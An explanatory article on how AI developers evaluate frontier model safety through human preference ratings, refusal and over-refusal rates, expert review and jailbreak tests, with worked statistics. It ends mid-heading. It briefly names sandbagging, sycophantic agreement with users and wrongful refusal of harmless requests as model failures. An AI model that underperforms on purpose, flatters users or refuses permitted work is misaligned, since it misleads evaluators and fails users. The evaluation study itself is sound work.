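# Human feedback, refusal rates and expert review in the safety evaluation of frontier AI models

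## The three kinds of test and the questions they answer

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to whatever a user types. Before a developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI releases a new model, its staff and outside testers try to find out what harm the model might do. Harm could come from people misusing the model, from mistakes such as wrong medical advice, or from a refusal to help a person who badly needs an answer.

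Much of the testing is automatic, but three kinds of evidence depend on a judgement about an answer. In a human feedback evaluation, people chat with a model or read its answers, and compare or rate them. A refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that the model declines, so interpreting it requires knowing what the set contains. In expert review, people with professional knowledge of a subject judge what the model writes or what it helps others to do. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document that reports their tests of a model before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice.

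### One request, three judgements

In a hypothetical case, a parent writes that a two-year-old has been playing in the shed beside an open bottle of garden pesticide, names the product, and asks what dose is dangerous. The developer has two candidate models. Model A replies that it cannot discuss poisonous doses and tells the parent to ring a poison centre at once. Model B also mentions the poison centre, but it lists the symptoms to watch for and says what dose would be dangerous for the child's weight.

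Raters read the two answers side by side, without knowing which model wrote which. Most of them prefer B, because it deals with the question and A sounds evasive. A model's win rate is the share of many such pairs in which raters prefer its answer. Raters are good judges of how an answer comes across to a reader, but hardly any of them could check the dose.

A grader model, a language model that labels another model's answers, then reads the same two texts. It marks A as a refusal and B as compliance. Since the parent's request is legitimate, A's answer counts as an over-refusal. For harmful requests, the developer would instead ask the grader whether the answer gives any help with the harm, and A would score well. This grading is cheap and requires little knowledge of toxicology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes automatic grading of tens of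 thousands of test prompts per model.

One of the two things the toxicologist has to settle is whether the answer is right. Suppose B's dose applies to the diluted spray, but the bottle in the shed holds the concentrate. A parent who trusted the figure might delay urgent treatment. B, which the raters liked and the grader passed, would then be the dangerous answer, and the answer the grader marked down would contain the advice a toxicologist would have put first.

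The other question is whether the answer would help a poisoner, who could send the same message while posing as a worried parent. The toxicologist might not be very concerned about this, since B's figure adds little if the label on the bottle already gives the hazard. A later answer about how to escape detection would be more worrying.

That last judgement compares what a person could do with the model with what the same person could do without it. An uplift trial measures the difference directly. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains the usual design, in which one group works with the model and a control group has only other resources, such as web search. Such trials are slow and expensive, and developers do not run one for every model.

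Experts also do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly to find its faults. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt to the model and follow up on a partial answer. Not all red-teamers are specialists; Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms both to choose between answers and to do adversarial testing.

The problems a red team finds are much more informative than its failure to find others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to identify risks does not mean they are low, and that the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of attempts can all change the outcome. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether a user could have acted on it. In the pesticide case, a red-teamer would record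 that the model gave a dose and stop there. It would take further work to establish whether the dose was correct and whether someone who owns the bottle would already know it.

### Ability and willingness

What a model can do and what it will do for a user who asks are separate safety questions. Model A's refusal does not show whether it can provide the dangerous dose, since it could refuse whether or not it contains that information.

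*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophical literature, under which a system has a capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Having the capability is competence, and showing it on a particular occasion is performance. A test records only performance, so a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that something kept the model from showing it. Refusals and poor prompting can do this, as can sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test.

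Researchers often call the other side of the distinction propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. They argue that comparing a task's demands with a system's abilities is not enough to predict how the system will behave, especially where safety is concerned. Anthropic writes of a model's "willingness" to respond, which is shorthand for how often the model complies and implies no view about what goes on inside it.

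Developers need both answers because each affects how to interpret the other. If a model has no useful knowledge of poisons, failing to refuse questions about them does little damage, though it may still be bad behaviour. If a model has expert knowledge, safety depends on how well its refusals and other protections hold. These protections work only while the developer controls the model, because a thief who copied its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could remove the refusals.

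The Frontier Model Forum separates two sets of tests. Maximal capability evaluations measure the upper limit of a dangerous ability before the developer adds protections. Testers may use any tool that fits the threat they have in mind, including further training and extra software around the model, and the developer uses the result to decide what protection the model needs. Safeguard evaluations then measure how much risk remains with the protections in place. The Forum advises developers to repeat them whenever the training data or the protections change, when the model gains a new tool, and when it becomes part of a larger system.

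### Which version the testers had in front of them

A model changes throughout its training and again when the developer builds a product around it, so "the model refused" can refer to several different systems.

A snapshot is a copy of the model from one point in its training. Testing snapshots lets a developer catch problems while there is still time to correct them, and shows whether a dangerous ability is growing. Different abilities do not always improve together. Anthropic noticed that some snapshots of Claude Opus 4 did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. As a precaution, it compiled the scores from all the snapshots for the people who would decide on the safeguards.

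A helpful-only model is a version of a model without trained-in refusals. Testers use it to measure ability, since it will attempt tasks that the public version would decline. They can ask the helpful-only version of Model A the parent's question to find out whether A had a correct figure to withhold. The public never gets this version, so its answers don't show what an ordinary user would see.

The release candidate, which is the final model with its refusals trained in, comes next, along with the product around it. Measures against misuse are called safeguards. They include trained refusals, system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), classifiers that block certain requests or answers, account monitoring, and rules about who gets access. Developers combine safeguards because one may catch what another misses. A system prompt in a consumer app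 might instruct the model to put the poison centre's number at the top of any answer about a child, while a company that buys bare access to the same model would have to add that instruction itself.

The version of the model tested can change between chapters of a system card, so readers have to check it for each result. Results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 generally come from the final snapshot with safeguards. But the chapter on harmful requests leaves out the real-time monitoring used in production, and it reports separate results for the model with no system prompt and the model in the claude.ai app with a near-final system prompt. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot to test attacks on its cyber safeguards, reasoning that safeguards work much the same from one snapshot to the next. That is plausible for a classifier outside the model, but less obvious for refusals,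 which further training can change.

### How far to trust a percentage

The developer needs many requests, not just one pesticide question, to estimate a rate, and then has to consider how much that rate depends on chance. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for measures of uncertainty alongside test results. The most common measure is the 95% confidence interval.

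Suppose the developer draws 1,000 harmless requests at random from a large pool, and the model declines 20 of them. The refusal rate is 2%. Another 1,000 from the same pool would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true rate 95% of the time. For a share *p* of *n* requests, a standard approximation is

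*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which here gives 2% ± 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. To halve the width, the developer needs four times as many requests. If a rival model declined 30 out of a separate 1,000, it would look half as bad again, but the difference of 1 point carries a margin of about 1.4 points, so the two models might well be equal.

Expert review usually relies on small samples, which leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a toxicologist reads 20 randomly chosen answers and finds nothing wrong. Even if the model gave dangerous advice 14% of the time, a sample of 20 would contain no dangerous answers about 5% of the time.

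The interval accounts only for random variation in which requests were sampled. If the pool contains no requests from frightened parents, or if the grader mistakes a brusque but correct answer for a refusal, sampling ten times as many requests will narrow the interval but won't correct the estimate.

### Whether the judges agree

All three kinds of evidence also depend on judges who may disagree about the same answer. Counting how often two judges agree on the same set of answers is a simple check, but it overstates their reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other. This is usually the case in safety testing, where most answers are fine.

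McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, traces the remedy to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who pointed out that raters who merely guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Banerjee and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, date to 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

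Suppose two raters each read the same 100 answers, each calls 90 of them safe, and they give the same label to 90. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

With those totals, the raters must both have said "safe" 85 times and "unsafe" 5 times, and split on the other 10. They agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. Because the test exists to find unsafe answers, 0.44 is a fairer description of their agreement than 90%.

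*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, gives a more extreme example, in which an observer who always answers "No" still seems to agree well with a colleague who often answers "No". The same would happen with a grader model that labelled everything safe. It would agree with either of the two raters in the worked example on 90 of the 100 answers, but its kappa would be 0.

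Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If the raters had each called half the answers safe and again agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from two test sets with very different shares of unsafe answers are therefore hard to compare.

### What the developer decides

The tests inform what NIST calls a "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy a system, though there are more options than yes or no for a finished model.

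The developer can release the model with its usual protections, or it can add safeguards even without proof that the model is dangerous. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance. The developer can also restrict access to vetted users or widen it in stages. Some releases combine these options. In June 2026, Anthropic offered one new model as Fable 5, for general use with extra blocks on high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners with the relevant blocks lifted.

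The remaining choice is to delay. A UK government paper on safety processes for frontier AI describes a practice in which companies set risk thresholds and the matching protections in advance, and are prepared to pause development or deployment if those protections are not in place. Developers still largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for anyone else to validate that judgement before release.

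## How people compare and rate models

For the pesticide question, raters read two answers and most chose B. A real human feedback evaluation collects hundreds or thousands of such choices, and the result depends heavily on who the raters are and what the developer asks of them.

### From a conversation to a win rate

The developer first recruits raters, many of them crowdworkers. For subjects such as law or medicine, it may look for people with professional training.

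The developer gives each rater written instructions, which can determine which answer the rater picks. A rater asked for the more helpful answer to the parent will probably pick B, but the same rater might pick A if asked for the less harmful one, since A gives no dose.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (March 2024) describes raters who chat with models on a set task and, at every turn, choose the better of two responses by the criteria in the instructions. Testers normally hide which model wrote which response so that a model's reputation cannot sway the vote. They also need to mix up the order, in case people favour whichever answer comes first. On Compar:IA, a public voting site run by the French government, users learn the models' names only after voting, and order seems to make no difference. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the response in position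 A won 49.94% of about 137,000 votes on the site.

Developers often calculate win rates for several models by comparing each with the same baseline model, which gets 50% by definition. Anthropic concedes that the votes in such comparisons are noisy and that crowdworkers' invented scenarios do not fully represent real use. It says it collects the votes anyway because they show differences that users care about and benchmarks miss.

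### From a win rate to an Elo difference

Some developers and most leaderboards report Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess, instead of win rates. If a model's win rate against the baseline is *p*, its lead in Elo points is

*d* = 400 log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means the odds of winning are ten to one. A 52% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 14 points, a 64% win rate to 100 points, and an 82% win rate, or odds of 4.56 to one, to about 263 points.

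Small leads take a lot of votes to establish. For a 95% confidence interval around 52% to exclude 50%, the margin has to be under 2 points:

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / *n*) < 0.02

which gives *n* of about 2,400 comparisons. Even that is a bare minimum. If the true rate is 52%, a test of that size will come out below 52% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. The developer would need about 4,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of a clear result. An observed 82%, on the other hand, would be clearly above 50% after only 30 comparisons.

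The formula also treats every choice as independent. Ten choices by one rater in one conversation give the developer less information than ten choices by different people, so the real margins of error are usually wider.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its predecessors

The figures of 82% and 52% come from Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* of June 2024. The models are long out of date, but few system cards give such a full set of preference results. The baseline was Claude 3 Opus, until then Anthropic's most capable model. Domain experts preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82% of the time in law, 73% in both finance and philosophy, and 68% in medicine.

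The safety results came from adversarial conversations. In the Claude 3 version of this test, crowdworkers tried to get the models to say something false or harmful, and a model won by giving the more honest or less harmful response. The table lists each model's win rate alongside its refusals on XSTest, a set of about two hundred harmless prompts that a model should never refuse.

| Model | Honesty win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Wrong refusals on XSTest |
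|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 52% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% | 50% | 33.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 42% | 55% | 35.1% |
| Helpful-only model | 12% | 17% | not reported |

In the Claude 3 tests, the helpful-only model lost about five in six comparisons on harmlessness, so the raters noticed when a model had no harmlessness training. Some of the gap may reflect the model's age, since it was derived from the older Claude 1.3.

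The other models are much harder to tell apart. Their harmlessness scores range from 47% to 55%, and the addendum doesn't give the number of comparisons, so it is unclear whether 52% differs from 50%. Claude 2.1, the oldest of the five models, had the highest score, at 55%. That corresponds to 35 Elo points, compared with 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which implies that Claude 2.1 would win about 53% of direct comparisons between the two.

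### Whether the raters were rewarding refusals

A model that refuses everything produces almost no harmful text, so raters looking for the less harmful response may have been picking refusals. Claude 2.1 fits this explanation well, since it wrongly refused 35.1% of the XSTest prompts. Anthropic also built further tests from harmless questions that Claude 2.1 had declined.

But Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku refused about as many XSTest prompts as Claude 2.1 and had no such advantage in the harmlessness ratings, where their win rates were 47% and 50%. In addition, XSTest measures refusals of harmless prompts, while the raters were deliberately trying to elicit harmful responses, and a model can be cautious with only one of these kinds of prompt.

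Anthropic's results from October 2024 also suggest that raters do not mainly reward refusals. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 89.2% of toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, while the original refused 96.4%. The upgrade's harmlessness win rate against the original was still close to even, at 48%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal was not a strong factor in the human preference data it examined.

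Refusals may therefore explain part of Claude 2.1's score, but probably not the whole pattern. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how often the winning response was a refusal.

In the October tests, Anthropic's red team found that the new Claude 3.5 Haiku did less harm than Claude 3 Haiku, particularly in languages other than English. But the raters gave the new model a harmlessness win rate of 43% and the old one 49%, against the same baseline. The two groups used different prompts, so both results could be right, but anyone who saw only the win rates would have concluded that safety had got worse.

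### Rating each answer on its own

A win rate only measures how a model compares with other models, which is a serious drawback for safety. If two models both give a poisoner useful help every time, each will win about half of its comparisons against the other, just as two safe models would.

Absolute rating avoids this problem. Raters see one answer at a time and mark whether it violates a written policy. Meta used this approach for its Llama 2 models in 2023, with several raters judging each answer. This gives a violation rate, which a developer can compare with a fixed limit or with the rate for last year's model.

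Using several raters removes some of the noise. If three raters each make mistakes on 10% of answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Mistakes are often related, though. If an answer overlooks that a pesticide dose applies to the diluted spray, three lay raters are all likely to miss the error and pass the answer.

When violations are rare, absolute rating might give two models the same score of zero even though one is noticeably more careful, a difference that a side-by-side comparison could reveal. Absolute rating also relies on the policy being clear about borderline answers, whereas a rater can often say which of two answers is worse without knowing exactly what counts as a violation.

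### Honesty ratings for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic was still using paired comparisons in February 2026, but for a narrower purpose. The human feedback test in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers only honesty. Crowdworkers chatted with Claude models and tried to get them to say things that were untrue. Raters compared the models' answers for honesty, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the baseline.

Opus 4.6 had the highest win rate when it used extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic gives the win rates only in a chart. It also warns that the comparison may not be fair to other models, because this test allowed 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, while the card's other honesty tests allowed 16,000.

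Crowdworkers can catch a model contradicting itself or inventing a source they happen to look up, but they will miss many plausible falsehoods. Anthropic therefore also asked the models obscure questions with known answers, and subtracted the share they got wrong from the share they got right. On this measure, a wrong guess scores worse than admitting uncertainty. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, as it had with the raters. That agreement makes the raters' verdict more credible, and few preference results are checked this way.

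### Raters' liking for agreement

Sycophancy is inappropriate agreement with the user. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. If raters like sycophantic answers, those answers will score higher in a preference test.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference for agreement in three existing collections of votes. They had a grader model score how far each response agreed with the user, then compared the chosen and rejected responses. In HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response, the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which contains choices collected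 from people in five countries to study differences in values. In all three, the most common result was that both responses agreed with the user equally.

Some of this preference for agreement is appropriate because users are often right, so the cases where they are wrong are more informative. For mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap in favor of responses that agreed with the user rose to 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, where people preferred the response that pushed back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who votes, what examples they see and what the instructions ask them to judge.

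Experiments that deliberately make the AI flattering find a clearer effect. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

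The difference in size probably arises because an experimenter can make one assistant flatter consistently, while two ordinary responses to the same prompt often agree with the user to the same degree. Comparing a normal model with an unusually flattering one would be more like the experiments.

### Length, bold type and votes

The French votes show how much presentation can matter. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed length, formatting and language together, allowing for which model wrote each response. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The same difference in length was associated with 8% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary with 17% higher odds.

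If two models are evenly matched, 11% higher odds raise one model's win rate from 50% to 52.6%. The voters and tasks differed from Anthropic's, but an effect of that size would be larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead on harmlessness.

Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, because a longer answer may be better for being more complete, and the adjustment removes credit for completeness as well as for padding. The adjusted ranking was not shown to match outside tests of ability any better than the raw one, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

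Length does not always affect people's choices much. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, the chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Inattention may be a bigger problem on public sites, where nobody pays the voters or checks their work. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French site's data, acknowledges that some users may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both responses carefully.

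### When the raters are clinicians

Professional raters should be better at spotting dangerous mistakes. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether their preferences measure safety, using 26,804 blinded comparisons by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness. A negative score meant a clinically significant failure.

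Clinicians most preferred gpt-oss-120b, the same model that fell 48 places in the French ranking. It also had the highest failure rate for harmlessness, 18.0%, while the second most preferred model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed 7.2% of the time. These rates are only roughly comparable because the models were not all tested on the same cases.

Comparisons within a pair are more reliable because one clinician scored both answers to the same question. In about 5,200 such pairs, the preferred answer scored lower than the other on harmlessness only 4% of the time. The two answers tied in about 42% of pairs, so the clinician had to choose on some other ground. Those votes contain no information about which answer was safer.

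Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from features of the answers. Length, clarity and completeness predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. This is weak evidence that presentation outweighs safety, because clarity and completeness are part of the substance of a medical answer and the two sets of features overlap. Refusals and advice to seek care barely predicted the votes, though refusals were rare in these data.

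### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and became the best-known public ranking of language models. Anyone can type a prompt, read two anonymous responses and vote for one. Chatbot Arena fits a score for each model to all the votes at once using the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to win rates in the same way as the Elo formula. The site can therefore rank models that have never been compared directly, assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A would tend to beat C.

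Developers care about their rank, and some could improve it through private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If a company publishes only the best of many scores, that score will on average reflect luck as well as the model's quality.

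The researchers, several of them from the AI company Cohere, entered the same model twice under different names to show the role of luck. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary of the findings, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

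LMArena responded in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the twin entries overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise, and that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test privately.

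With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. By a rough calculation, the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average through luck alone. A gain of 100 points would need real differences between the versions.

Fresh votes do not remove real differences between versions. LMArena thinks it is good if private tests help a company find its best model. The programmer Simon Willison, responding to an earlier statement by the site, objected that letting companies pick the top scorer and quietly drop the rest encourages them to game the ranking. For safety, real differences are the more serious concern. A company that picks the most popular of 27 versions may also be picking the one that flatters most or uses the most bold type, and that version would still win if the votes were counted with perfect accuracy.

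LMArena promised that if a company tests more than 10 models in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

### What ratings add to a safety judgement

Ratings are most useful when safety depends partly on how an answer affects the reader. An answer can contain nothing forbidden and still be cold to someone in distress, or so full of warnings that a reader gives up before reaching the advice. The direct way to find such problems is to ask people. Ratings can also reveal differences in honesty. In the 2024 results, the models with safety training ranged from 36% to 66% on honesty, a much wider spread than on harmlessness.

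Pairwise comparisons are a poor way to look for rare, severe harm. Suppose a model gives a lethally wrong answer once in every 10,000 conversations. A test with 2,400 comparisons, one per conversation, has only about a 21% chance of including a single case. If one appears and the rater recognises it, the model loses that comparison and its win rate drops by 0.04 percentage points, the same as if it had lost over a badly written poem.

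An absolute rating would at least record that answer as a violation. But even if raters find no violations in 2,400 answers, the true violation rate could still be about one in 800. Asking raters to provoke the model makes failures more likely to appear, but the raters have to know enough to recognise them.

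## How refusal rates are measured

A rare failure may never turn up in a few thousand ordinary conversations. In a refusal test, the developer therefore writes risky requests in advance, sends them all to the model and counts how often it responds badly.

### From a usage policy to two rates

Developers start from their usage policy, which sets out what people may not use the model for. For each area of the policy, such as fraud or self-harm, they write a harmful set of requests that clearly break the rules and an acceptable set on the same subjects that the model should answer. The parent's question about the pesticide would go in the acceptable set, while a message from someone who names the same product and wants to kill a neighbour's dog would go in the harmful one.

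The developer collects the model's answers, often in several languages, and has a grader model label each one. OpenAI, for example, uses language models to check whether an answer breaks the relevant policy. Graders make mistakes, which matter most when the true rate is close to zero. The labels give two rates:

harmless response rate = harmful requests that got no help with the harm / all harmful requests

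over-refusal rate = acceptable requests that the model declined / all acceptable requests

A rise in the harmless response rate is clearly an improvement only if the over-refusal rate hasn't risen with it. A model can reach a harmless response rate of 100% by declining every request, but its over-refusal rate will then also be 100%. Conversely, an over-refusal rate of 0% doesn't show that a model is safe, since a model that never declines would achieve it and may help with every harmful request.

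The harmless response rate counts any answer that doesn't help with the harm, including one that refers the user to a helpline, while the over-refusal rate counts only requests that the model declines. If a model answered the parent with a vague paragraph about storing chemicals safely, a strict grader might call that a refusal and a lenient one might not.

Anthropic's tests of Claude as a coding agent show why both rates matter. They use 61 malicious cybersecurity requests and 61 permitted ones, with each request run ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious runs, compared with 89.0% for Claude Opus 5. But Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 91.6% of the permitted runs, compared with 99.8% for Opus 5. The repeats make the test look bigger than it is. Sonnet 5's lead on malicious requests is about 20 runs, which could all come from two requests. Its deficit on permitted requests is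 about 50 runs, which must come from at least five requests.

### Both rates for Claude Opus 5

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a much larger test of ordinary chat. The harmful and acceptable requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic ran them without a system prompt through the API, which companies use to build the model into their own products, and again in the claude.ai configuration, with its system prompt.

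| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available | 0.03% | not available |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

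On the API, Opus 5 had the lowest harmless response rate of the five models. The 1.1-point gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is too large to be sampling noise, since both margins of error are under 0.2 points. Anthropic attributes the lower rate mainly to questions about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where answers meant to reduce harm sometimes gave too much practical detail. A test that counted only refusals would have scored those answers the same as good ones.

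Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 on both measures, so the lower rate isn't simply a result of refusing less. There is more sign of a trade-off on claude.ai, where Sonnet 5 had the highest harmless response rate and an over-refusal rate more than three times that of Opus 5. Anthropic describes Opus 5's 0.47% as the best over-refusal result on claude.ai among these models, but Fable 5's 0.49% is well within the margin of error.

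An overall rate can also hide a weak area. Anthropic gives separate API figures for Opus 5 on child safety (100%), suicide and self-harm (99.28%) and disordered eating (96.89%). All three are above the overall rate of 96.34%, so the weakest area must be one without a published figure.

### What the system prompt bought and cost

Given 10,000 harmful requests, Opus 5 would give about 366 harmful answers through the API and 146 on claude.ai. Given 10,000 acceptable requests, it would wrongly decline 9 through the API and 47 on claude.ai. The claude.ai configuration would therefore give about 220 fewer harmful answers than the API and wrongly decline 38 more acceptable requests.

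Real users don't send equal numbers of harmful and acceptable requests. If there are more than about six acceptable requests on these subjects for every harmful one, the wrong refusals that the claude.ai configuration causes outnumber the harmful answers it prevents. The configuration could still be worthwhile, since helping with a serious crime usually does more damage than refusing a reasonable question.

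Some of the difference between the API and claude.ai results may come from extended thinking rather than the system prompt. The API results combine runs with thinking on and off, while claude.ai offers Opus 5 only with thinking on. Anthropic could separate the two effects by publishing API results from only the runs with thinking on.

Neither configuration includes the real-time checks that Anthropic adds in production, which can greatly change refusal rates. Fable 5 has an over-refusal rate of 0.01% in the table. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, the fields where Anthropic had put extra blocks on the model.

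### Testing whole conversations

People often reach a harmful request gradually, or reveal only after several messages that they are in danger. To test how a model handles such conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's goals and tactics. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays that user in a conversation with the model under test. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

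| Area | Appropriate conversations, API | Appropriate conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Child safety | 86% (±4) | 99% (±2) |
| Election integrity | 91% (±4) | 91% (±5) |

In the table, the claude.ai configuration helped a great deal on self-harm and not at all on elections. Each area has its own marking scheme, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer on elections than on self-harm.

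The intervals are wide because the tests have few conversations. The election test has 120. For a score of 91% on a test of that size, the formula for a 95% interval gives ±5 points, which matches Anthropic's margin for claude.ai. Applied to the margins for the self-harm scores, the same formula gives about 100 conversations on the API and between 40 and 50 on claude.ai.

Even so, the rise from 69% to 90% is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. Comparisons between models are much less certain. On the API, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and Mythos 5 scored 54%, but neither is clearly worse than Opus 5.

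For single messages about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5's harmless response rate on the API was 99.28%. The conversation test is longer and sets a higher standard, since an answer can avoid assisting self-harm and still be a bad one for someone in distress. The policy experts also read the transcripts and found that some of Opus 5's replies were long and roundabout, speculated about diagnoses or gave too much detail. Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt to tell the model to be concise where appropriate, avoid naming methods and leave diagnosis to professionals.

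Anthropic had relied on the same remedy for Fable 5, which it found had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. In the later tests with Opus 5, Fable 5 scored 58% on the API and 96% on claude.ai. A company that builds a product on the API doesn't get these instructions automatically, and Anthropic advises it to add comparable protections.

### When every model scores 99%

Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, had a harmless response rate of 99.78% on Anthropic's single-message test. The test is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they can hardly improve. A successor that halved the number of failures would gain only 0.11 percentage points.

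Anthropic updates its tests between releases, and scores for the same model vary from one system card to the next, so these figures are not enough to conclude that Opus 5, at 96.34%, is less safe than Opus 4.5. It is better to compare Opus 5 with the other models in its own system card.

OpenAI's standard tests became too easy to show further improvement, so it replaced them with a harder set called Production Benchmarks, described in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The new tests use conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, and OpenAI built them around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

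Testing a new model on cases that earlier models got wrong exaggerates its improvement. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 requests, and the developer keeps the 100 or so that it failed. If the developer ran the same model on those 100 again, it would get about 90 right and seem to have improved enormously. Real failures are less random than this, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still favours the newer model.

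OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI had other models write prompts that would work on earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld unsafe help in 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra in 97.3%. Sol's low score was expected because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so the gap exaggerates the general improvement. Astra's score is more informative because half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

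### Safe completions

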